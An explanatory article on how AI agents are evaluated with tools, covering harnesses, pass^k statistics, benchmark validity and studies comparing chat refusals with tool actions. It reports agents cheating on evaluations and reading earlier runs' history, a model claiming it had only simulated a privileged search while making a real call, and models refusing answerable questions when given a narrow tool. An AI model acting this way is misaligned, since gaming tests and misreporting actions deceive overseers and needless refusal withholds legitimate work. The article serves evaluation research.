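# Evaluating AI systems in environments with tools

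## How an evaluation with tools works

An evaluation with tools tests an AI system that can take actions as well as give answers. The system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text one short piece, or token, at a time. During the test, the model can call tools, which are functions outside the model such as a calculator, a search engine, a code interpreter or the commands of a company database. A language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding what to do next, is called an agent, and many people call these tests agent evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes them as tests of whether models can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve problems such as debugging software or finding security holes.

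Older tests of language models give the model one prompt and score its one reply. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this static setup with the closed loop of an agent test, where each action can change the environment, which then affects the next action. Evaluators can therefore inspect the sequence of actions the agent took and the changes it made to the environment, as well as its reply.

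### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a software format called Harbor, which stores every task as an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be solved. To run the task, an evaluator needs the parts in the table below. The last column previews a small example about the length of the Nile.

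| Part | What it is | In the Nile example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model under test | Any model that can write tool calls |
| Tools | Functions outside the model that it can call | A search function and a calculator |
| Environment | Everything the agent can observe or change during the task | A fixed copy of an encyclopedia |
| Harness | The software that supplies instructions, offers tools, runs the loop and sets limits | A short program that passes text between the model and the tools |
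| Limits | The most steps, time or tokens that one attempt can use | Ten tool calls and 4,000 tokens |
| Grader | The program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded | A program that compares the final answer with 489.5 |

A run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript is the full record of every message, call and result. Many papers call the harness a scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records runs and adds up grades. The guide points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its agent harness together.

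Limits on a run, such as a maximum number of steps, can determine whether it succeeds. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) stopped their agent after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. They could justify these limits because only about one in a hundred of the runs that ended in a correct answer had used all the steps, and allowing more steps did not improve the results. If a limit had cut off a fifth of the promising runs, the results would have reflected the agent's speed as much as its ability.

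### One task, step by step

The *ReAct* paper also describes the loop compactly. At step t the agent has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_(t-1), a_(t-1), o_t), which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a_t | c_t) that it chooses a_t as its next action. The harness carries out the action, the environment returns a new observation, and the action and observation join the context. A written thought also counts as an action, but it changes only the context.

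*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of how a program that only writes text can use a tool. The model writes the tool's name and an input, followed by a special marker. The surrounding software then pauses the writing, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

Suppose the task is to look up the length of the Nile in the encyclopedia and calculate how many hours a boat would need to travel that distance at a steady 14 kilometres an hour.

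1. The harness sends the model the question, a description of the two tools and the limits. The model decides that it lacks the length and calls the search function with the words "length of the Nile".
2. The search function returns 6,853 km (a figure that appears in one of the *Toolformer* examples). The model checks the unit against the speed, finds that they match and decides that it needs no second search.
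3. The model calls the calculator with 6853 / 14. The calculator returns 489.5.
4. The model decides that it has what it needs and gives 489.5 hours as its final answer. The harness ends the run and saves the transcript, and the grader marks a success.

The model can fail at any step. It can search for the wrong river, overlook the figure in the search result, divide the numbers in the wrong order, or get 489.5 back and report a different answer. The transcript shows which of these happened.

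A chat-only test gives the same model the same question with no tools, so it has to answer from memory. Suppose it replies "475 hours". The record then contains only the question, the reply and a mark of "wrong". An examiner might notice that 475 times 14 is 6,650, another widely quoted length for the Nile, and infer that the model remembered a different figure and divided correctly. If the reply had been 480, the examiner couldn't infer even that. Asking the model to show its working helps the examiner check the arithmetic, but doesn't show whether the model would have looked the figure up or used the search result instead of the figure it remembered.

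Chat-only tests and evaluations with tools differ more when a task changes files or records. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends a run by saying it has booked the flight. The run succeeds only if the database contains a reservation, but a chat-only test can record only what the agent said. An evaluation with a database can use state-based grading, which judges a run by the files or records it leaves behind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use this method in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. A program compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave, and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. They acknowledge that this method can miss policy violations. For example, an agent can return the right item without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but still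 leaves the database correct.

### Why test with tools, and what the tools confuse

The simplest reason to include tools is that they supply things language models lack. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists current information and precise computation among the weaknesses of a model on its own. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves the point using a problem whose solution contains the output of a function that looks like m random bits. A model that can call the function copies the output, but a model that can't has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^(-m), which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

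A second argument for tools is that code lets a model do long calculations in few tokens. A short program can check ten million numbers, and writing it takes a few dozen tokens however many numbers there are. A model that reasons in prose has to write out every check, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the size of the problem. For any token limit an evaluator sets, there is a problem size at which only the model with the code tool can finish. If tools help models in these ways, scores should rise when evaluators add them, and rise most on tasks that need an outside fact or a long calculation.

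The proof covers what a model could do, which may be better than what it does. Lin and Xu argue that a model loses nothing by having tools, because it can always decline to call them and behave like a model without them. Real models do not always decline when they should. Shi and colleagues found in their transcripts that Google's Gemini models relied heavily on web search and sometimes replaced a correct first hypothesis with conflicting material from the web. The prediction should therefore allow that tools may bring no gain, or even a loss, on questions a model can already answer.

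When a program crashes or a search comes back empty, the agent sees the result and can try something else, whereas in a chat test the model gets only one attempt. Agents should therefore be able to recover from mistakes that would ruin a single reply. Long tasks should also expose problems that short ones hide, since Anthropic engineers warn that mistakes can propagate and compound over many steps.

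A model with tools can do harm that a model limited to writing text cannot, such as refunding the wrong customer, deleting a file or tampering with the program that grades it. CAISI reports that it and other evaluators have found agents using their tools to cheat on the evaluation. If abilities and failures of this kind appear only when a model can act, good behaviour in chat should be an unreliable guide to behaviour with tools. This prediction, like the others, needs to be tested by experiment.

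Every part added to the test can change the score, which makes measurement difficult. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that a reported score reflects the whole configuration of model, harness and environment. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework* collects examples from practice. One provider's filter can reject a prompt that another provider accepts, and the evaluation then counts the rejection as the agent's failure. A tool description that works with one interface produces an error in another. Harnesses also differ in how they feed earlier steps back to the model, and a model that receives its past errors clearly labeled is more likely to correct them.

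How much the harness and grader affect a score depends on how faulty they are. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses, and used a statistical model to separate the contributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the choice of model accounted for a range of 0.451 and the choice of harness for a range of 0.087, so the model mattered about five times as much. But 0.087 is almost nine percentage points, more than enough to reverse the ranking of two models of similar strength. The comparison also covered only four harnesses, all established products or research tools, so it provides little evidence about faulty harnesses or graders. The Anthropic guide describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. The grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991..., some instructions were ambiguous,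 and some tasks had random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

### One attempt or several

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a model's output is partly random and small differences in computing hardware can add to the variation. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report one or more of three figures. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Each is an average over the tasks in the benchmark.

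Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The measure suits work in which one good attempt is enough and someone can recognise it. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when a test program could pick out a correct solution, but only 44.5% when the selection relied on the model's own confidence. Yao and Shinn's team introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where one good attempt is not enough because every customer with the same request should get the same result.

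To estimate either figure, run a task n times and count the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n runs. Of these, C(n-c, k) contain nothing but failures and C(c, k) nothing but successes. For a single task this gives

pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the mean over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 4, there are 210 ways to pick four runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 0.33. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because two failures cannot fill four places.

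Raising the observed success rate to the power k, instead of doing the counting, overestimates pass^k on average. The observed rate varies around the true one, and raising it to a power enlarges overestimates more than underestimates. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased. If a task has a true success rate of 80%, its pass^4 is 0.41, but an evaluator who runs it 20 times and raises the observed rate to the fourth power will get 0.44 on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, includes a formula of this kind, applied to each task before averaging, but the error there is small.

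Averaging before taking the power causes a much larger error. For example, an agent might always solve five of ten tasks and solve each of the other five 80% of the time.

| | Five easy tasks | Five harder tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| pass@4 | 1 | 1 - 0.2^4 = 0.998 | 0.999 |
| pass^4 | 1 | 0.8^4 = 0.41 | 0.70 |

The overall pass@1 isn't enough to calculate pass^k, which also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. Raising 0.90 to the fourth power gives 0.66, which would be correct if the agent had a 90% chance on every task, but here it has a 90% chance on none of them. It always solves the five easy tasks, and all its failures are on the other five, so pass^k falls toward 0.50 as k grows. In a benchmark with nine tasks always solved and one never solved, pass^k would stay at 0.90 for every k.

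Tasks in real benchmarks vary in difficulty. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%. Uneven difficulty also affects pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of every attempt failing falls exponentially with more attempts on any single problem, but its average over many problems falls far more slowly because a few of them are very hard.

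All of these figures rest on the assumption that runs do not influence one another. *Bank-World* (2026), which gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, states that its pass^k forecasts k fresh successes only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed. In one case where runs were not independent, Anthropic's engineers found Claude reading the version history that earlier runs had left in the environment, which gave the later runs an unfair advantage.

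### Task validity and outcome validity

Counting results carefully does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which include two conditions for a sound test. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

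Some airline tasks in *τ-bench* lack task validity. They involve a request that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is an unchanged one. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, even if it hasn't read the rules. SWE-bench Verified has a problem with outcome validity. It has agents repair faults in real software and grades each repair by running tests, but a wrong repair can pass because the tests do not cover every situation.

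The Nile question could have both faults. A model that remembered 6,853 km could answer without searching, so the task would no longer measure the ability to search. A grader that accepted any reply containing "489.5" would pass a model that gave both 475 and 489.5 without choosing between them.

### From single calls to whole environments

Researchers had connected language models to tools before 2022. Hu and colleagues trace the idea through WebGPT, which browsed the web to answer long questions, and MRKL, in which the model passes parts of a problem to specialised modules. *ReAct*, in October 2022, combined written reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. It used a Google model, a few worked examples in the prompt, and three commands for searching Wikipedia, reading it and submitting an answer. The loop did better than reasoning without tools on checking factual claims (60.9% against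 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combine several articles (27.4% against 29.4%), where uninformative searches accounted for 23% of the failures examined. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the method's success in household planning games to prompt examples that closely resembled the test tasks. *Toolformer*, in February 2023, taught tool use through training instead of the prompt. A model inserted trial calls into ordinary text and was then trained on the text with only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. On one set of arithmetic problems it scored 40.4% with its tools and 14.8% with them switched off. It could not feed the output of one tool into another, so it could not have answered the Nile question.

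Evaluations expanded as agents became more capable. Hu and colleagues describe how they moved from checking whether a model writes a valid call with the right arguments to checking whether it completes a whole task. The *ReAct* experiments already included WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, where the agent had to search, choose options and buy. In 2024, *τ-bench* added a simulated customer and a rulebook. SWE-bench placed agents in real software repositories, Terminal-Bench included tasks such as building an operating-system kernel from source code, and OSWorld gave agents an entire desktop computer, with grading scripts that inspect files, settings and databases afterwards. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 similar suites since 2024. When they ran 54 benchmarks through Harbor, the best models scored above 90% on 13 of them, leaving little room to measure further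 improvement. About a third of the hardest tasks that reached their human reviewers were broken.

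## Experiments comparing the same model with and without tools

The most direct way to measure how tools affect a model's performance is to give it the same tasks with and without tools and compare the scores. Few published comparisons are that simple, because developers who add tools usually also allow longer runs, write new instructions or switch to another harness, and any of these can change the score by itself.

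### Question sets scored both ways

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, some with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, reports a score of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web, read pages and run code, with websites known to discuss the exam blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a list of its results on Hacker News.

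Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points amounts to about 198 more correct answers. This is a net figure, because tools can also turn right answers into wrong ones. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about one point, so chance doesn't explain the gain. Mythos 5 gained less, at 5.5 points, but chance could explain the difference between the two gains, because it combines four scores and could have a standard error as large as two points.

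In the condition with tools, Mythos Preview's harness also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, replacing earlier steps with a shorter version, so that a run could continue for up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9-point difference may come from the longer runs.

In mathematics, a code interpreter should help most with long calculations. *Toolformer*'s gain on arithmetic fits that expectation, but the best current models already score too high on contest problems to repeat the experiment there. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, so another tool could add at most 0.2 percentage points.

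Code can still improve scores on GDP.pdf, a test with 100 prompts about real documents. The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 72.7% in Anthropic's own harness and 87.6% when it also had Python tools. Fable 5 also has a score of 29.8% on the same prompts, but under a strict pass rule that the two higher scores do not seem to follow. The difference between 29.8% and 72.7% is therefore poor evidence of the harness's effect.

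### The same tools with and without guidance

An agent can have a tool and not know how to use it. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) kept the tools fixed and varied the guidance that came with them. Its agents type terminal commands to operate working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Of the 44 tasks, 20 measure whether the agent gets the work done and 24 measure safety. Six models attempted every task five times in each condition, for 7,224 runs.

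The guidance consisted of skill files and a general prompt. The skill files gave the command syntax, parameters and common usage patterns for each service, and the agent opened them when it needed them. The prompt added ten rules, such as processing every item instead of only the first few. In OpenClaw, the only harness that ran all six models, agents with neither the skill files nor the prompt completed 0% to 8% of the 20 work tasks. With both, the top five models completed 53% to 63%, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 39%.

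Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor" rather than a capability floor, because the agents lacked facts about their surroundings, such as which commands existed. Between 39% and 65% of the unguided runs ended within three steps, and agents without skill files made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. The same models did over half the work once they had some text to read, so the low scores can't mean that the tasks were beyond them. The scores may still reflect a weakness, since working out how an unfamiliar tool operates is also an ability. A company that installed these agents without guidance would get results close to the 0–8%.

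For some models the experiment covered all four combinations of the two parts, which allows a check on how the gains add up. The interaction between two changes is

interaction = both - skills only - prompt only + neither

Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw scored 56% with both the ten rules and the skill files and 0% with neither, and the interaction was -60 points. The two scores with only one part must therefore total 116, an average of 58%. Adding one part seems to raise the score by almost 60 points on average, while adding the other afterwards seems to bring no further gain. This complicates the idea of an information floor, because the ten rules are mostly about conduct, while the command syntax is in the skill files. The stronger models may have needed only a push to look for the commands themselves.

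The choice of harness has a large effect when one harness leaves out something the agent needs. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has built-in tool definitions. With full guidance, no model's score differed by more than six points between OpenClaw and the harness made by the model's developer, which is consistent with the modest effect Shi and colleagues found among established harnesses.

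The evidence that there is a gain is stronger than the evidence for its size. The researchers refined the guidance on the same tasks they later used for scoring, so they treat the improvement as an upper limit for new tasks. With 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs from 42% to 82%, and the differences among the top five models are not statistically significant.

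### Changing the harness

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. One harness was the *ReAct* loop of alternating thought and action. Another divided the work among three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

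The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness and 56% in *ReAct*. These figures exclude runs that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code the evaluation software couldn't read. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The errors arose when agents fetched web pages, and questions that require many pages may be harder than average, so excluding the failed runs could inflate the scores of the harnesses they affected. A fair estimate is probably between 14 and 28 points.

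The harnesses also had different tools. *ReAct* had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two shared a search tool, a text editor and the same code tools. For Opus, those two had almost the same estimated advantage over *ReAct*. Nearly all of Opus's gap therefore appears when both the loop and the tools change, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Even with identical tools, scores differed between the two harnesses, but which harness did better depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions with the plan-first harness and 75.2% with the three-role one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 22.6% on the easier questions with the plan-first harness, clearly below its scores with both other harnesses.

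Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Anthropic gives an example that fits the prediction. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with helper tools, but Fable 5 finished it using only the screen images.

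The smaller gaps are less reliable. The gap between the best and worst harness can't be negative, so even three equally good harnesses would show a positive gap by chance. Chance could explain some or all of the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, but not the 28-point gap, because a direct comparison of the two harnesses also gave a confidence interval well above zero.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 15 models and more than 400,000 runs. It moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness, kept each benchmark's rules for success, and compared the results with scores from the original harnesses. If the original harnesses had suited every model equally well, the scores would have stayed about the same.

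| Model and task set | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, database tasks | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-2-70B, web shopping | 5.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama-2-70B, digital card game | 21.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, *τ²-bench* retail | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, *τ-bench* retail | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, *τ-bench* retail | 61.2% | 28.7% |

Some scores rose and others fell, even for the same model. Transcripts suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on the database tasks because the original harness required actions in a text format that the model often got wrong. Two models switched places in the ranking on *τ-bench*'s retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's wordier output, which delayed its tool calls or broke their format.

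A shared harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models poorly. GPT-4o had already solved 61.2% of the retail tasks elsewhere, so 28.7% understates what it can do. The shared harness also stopped agents after a fixed number of steps, and 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures came from reaching that limit. Some of the differences in the table may have other causes, such as changes in a model's version since its original test. Rankings don't always reverse when the harness changes. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), which used 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks. Absolute scores were hard to predict across harnesses, but the order of the agents stayed stable.

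### When an unneeded tool makes answers worse

Lin and Xu's argument that tools can't hurt assumes that a model can ignore them and answer as before. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 500 questions that models could answer from memory. Each question was close in subject to a tool that couldn't answer it. For example, a model might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather when it has a tool for looking up the current weather. Six models received the same questions with and without the tool, and had no instructions to use or avoid it.

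Without the tool, the models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. With it, they answered 63.5%.

| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
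| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its answers while calling the tool in fewer than one run in twelve, so unnecessary calls can't be the main cause. In one example, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. Paturi and colleagues propose that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on the questions they may answer. Flash-Lite would have scored very well on a test of whether a model avoids calling irrelevant tools.

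Two further results support this explanation. Performance fell most in subjects where the tool's function was closest to the question. With a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. The researchers also added a short instruction that tools are optional and do not restrict what the model may answer. This raised the average share of correct answers across the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. However, GPT-OSS 20B then used the tool less often on questions that needed it (72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%) and answered fewer of them correctly.

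The experiment used older and mostly small models, with one run per question and one tool at a time. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, so the drop in score depends on the model and may be absent from newer ones. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score higher on a benchmark without tools than with them for reasons unrelated to question difficulty.

### Separating tools from tokens, time and instructions

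The comparisons differ in how much they changed besides access to tools.

| Comparison | Tools | Instructions | Tokens and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview | Changed | Tool descriptions added | Runs of up to 3 million tokens with tools |
| *CLAWSBENCH*, with and without guidance | Same | Changed | Free to vary; many unguided runs stopped early |
| GAIA, *ReAct* against the other harnesses | Changed | Changed | Measured; *ReAct* used the most |
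| GAIA, plan-first against three-role | Same | Changed | Measured; fairly similar |
| *UniACE* against original harnesses | Call format changed | Changed | Measured in the shared harness only |
| *When Tools Get in the Way* | Changed | Same, apart from the tool description | Not measured |

*When Tools Get in the Way* comes closest to isolating the effect of access to a tool, and it measures a loss in performance. *CLAWSBENCH* isolates the effect of guidance, and the experiments with plan-first and three-role harnesses isolate the effect of how the work is organised. None of the experiments measures the gain from tools at a fixed token budget.

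To do that, an evaluator would need scores from more than two conditions. Let S(tools, long) be the score with tools and a large budget, and name the other conditions in the same way. The usual comparison then splits into two parts:

S(tools, long) - S(no tools, short) = [S(tools, short) - S(no tools, short)] + [S(tools, long) - S(tools, short)]

The first bracket is the effect of tools at a small budget, and the second is the effect of extra budget once the model has tools. A fourth condition, with a large budget but no tools, would show whether more thinking could have replaced the tools. The two effects may also change in size if the evaluator adds the budget before the tools, just as the effects of the two kinds of guidance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the order in which they were added.

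Using more tokens and time does not reliably raise scores. On the harder GAIA questions, *ReAct* averaged 22.0 tool calls, 4,800 output tokens and 151 seconds per run, while the plan-first harness averaged 6.4 calls, 2,900 tokens and 93 seconds. The three-role harness also used fewer calls, fewer tokens and less time than *ReAct*, and all five models scored higher with it, though the difference for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

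Effort settings, which control how long a model works on a task, also affect scores and costs. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares them on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software change is good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at the High setting and $44.70 at Max, where it scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. Developers' comparisons can also mix settings. Fable 5.2's headline score of 49.1% came from Xhigh, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium, so the eight-point gap may reflect effort as well as ability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model ranked first on the firm's index of benchmarks, using 275 million output tokens against a median of 72.8 million and taking about 44 minutes per task.

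### What low and high scores mean

Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities, for example by improving its instructions, tools and limits. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators elicited it poorly. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the others. It treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

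If the task and the grader are sound, a success shows that the model can do the task in at least one configuration, but a model that fails in one configuration may still succeed in another. Transcripts help to narrow down the cause of a failure. Invented commands point to missing guidance, rejected calls to a problem with the format, and unfinished runs to a limit that was too tight. If an agent has working tools, clear instructions and enough time but still reasons its way to a wrong answer, a lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation.

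A high score depends on both the model and the harness. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% in a harness that ran several agents, according to results on Hacker News. The multi-agent harness removed almost half of the failures, so someone who uses the model as a single agent should expect the lower score.

Some scores combine the results of two models. Fable 5's safeguards can pass a flagged question to Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5's standing fell when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. In one test on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as failures, it correctly answered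 about 58% of the remaining questions.

Starace recommends running a benchmark in at least one alternative harness to see whether the score depends heavily on the first harness. Evaluators who want to report only the better harness's score should choose the harness using separate tasks. Otherwise they will sometimes pick a harness that scored higher by chance on the questions they report.

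## Experiments comparing safety in chat and safety in action

To test whether a model's good behaviour in chat extends to tool use, researchers give it the same harmful request twice, once in chat and once with tools that could carry it out. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chat reply is a refusal. In the run with tools, a program checks each tool call against a fixed list of forbidden actions.

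### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts for *Behavior Beyond Text*, half harmful and half benign, about finance, healthcare, education and law. The harmful prompts form 384 sets of three: a chat version, an ordinary version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure, such as a user claiming special authority. The system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, was neutral, contained safety reminders or encouraged the model to use tools.

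Each field has five tools, such as one that places a trade and one that changes a student's grade. Every tool has one rule, so there are 20 forbidden actions in all. A rule is a short program that reads the tool's name and arguments. It can fire when a call requests protected health data, leaves out a required approval ticket, or fills in the ticket with "skip_approval". The rules also fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model, which is a rough estimate of their false alarm rate. The harness recorded the calls without executing them.

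The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to a forbidden call when the model has tools:

conditioned divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. In the ordinary version with tools, it made an unsafe tool call on 51.9% of those 289, or about 150 requests that a chat-only test would have counted as safe.

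Because the measure covers only requests refused in chat, a model can't lower its score just by refusing less often. But judging how informative a chat refusal is also requires the unsafe-call rate on the other requests, which can be calculated from the published rates. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 on requests it had refused in chat leaves 59 unsafe calls among the 95 it had not refused, or 62%. The last column of the table gives this rate for each model.

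| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, after a chat refusal | Unsafe with tools, no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is some evidence that a model will act safely, since all five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused. For Llama, the rate was less than half as high as on other requests. But the refusal rate is a poor way to compare how safely different models act. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen then acted on more than twice as many of them.

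Command R has the lowest divergence partly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. As a deployed agent it would do less harm, but it would also do less useful work, since it called tools on 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Adding pressure to the request raised divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt had a larger effect. Compared with the neutral prompt, they reduced divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Mistral's divergence barely changed, falling from 25% to 23%.

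In some runs the model refused and acted at the same time. A user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn it called the record tool with a made-up ID and the option for protected health data switched on. In another run Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files, but the harness had recorded a complete, working call. Software that executes calls automatically would have run both calls.

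### Separating the tools from the wording

*Behavior Beyond Text* varies the wording of its prompts as well as the model's access to tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the prompts for models with tools often name one and tell the model to use it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. They kept the text of each request the same and changed its context one step at a time, first adding instructions to behave as an agent, then the tools needed for the task, and finally an order to carry it out. When they first added the tools, they still instructed the model to answer in ordinary prose. They wrote three versions of each instruction and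 averaged the results so that the outcome would not depend on a single phrasing.

| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
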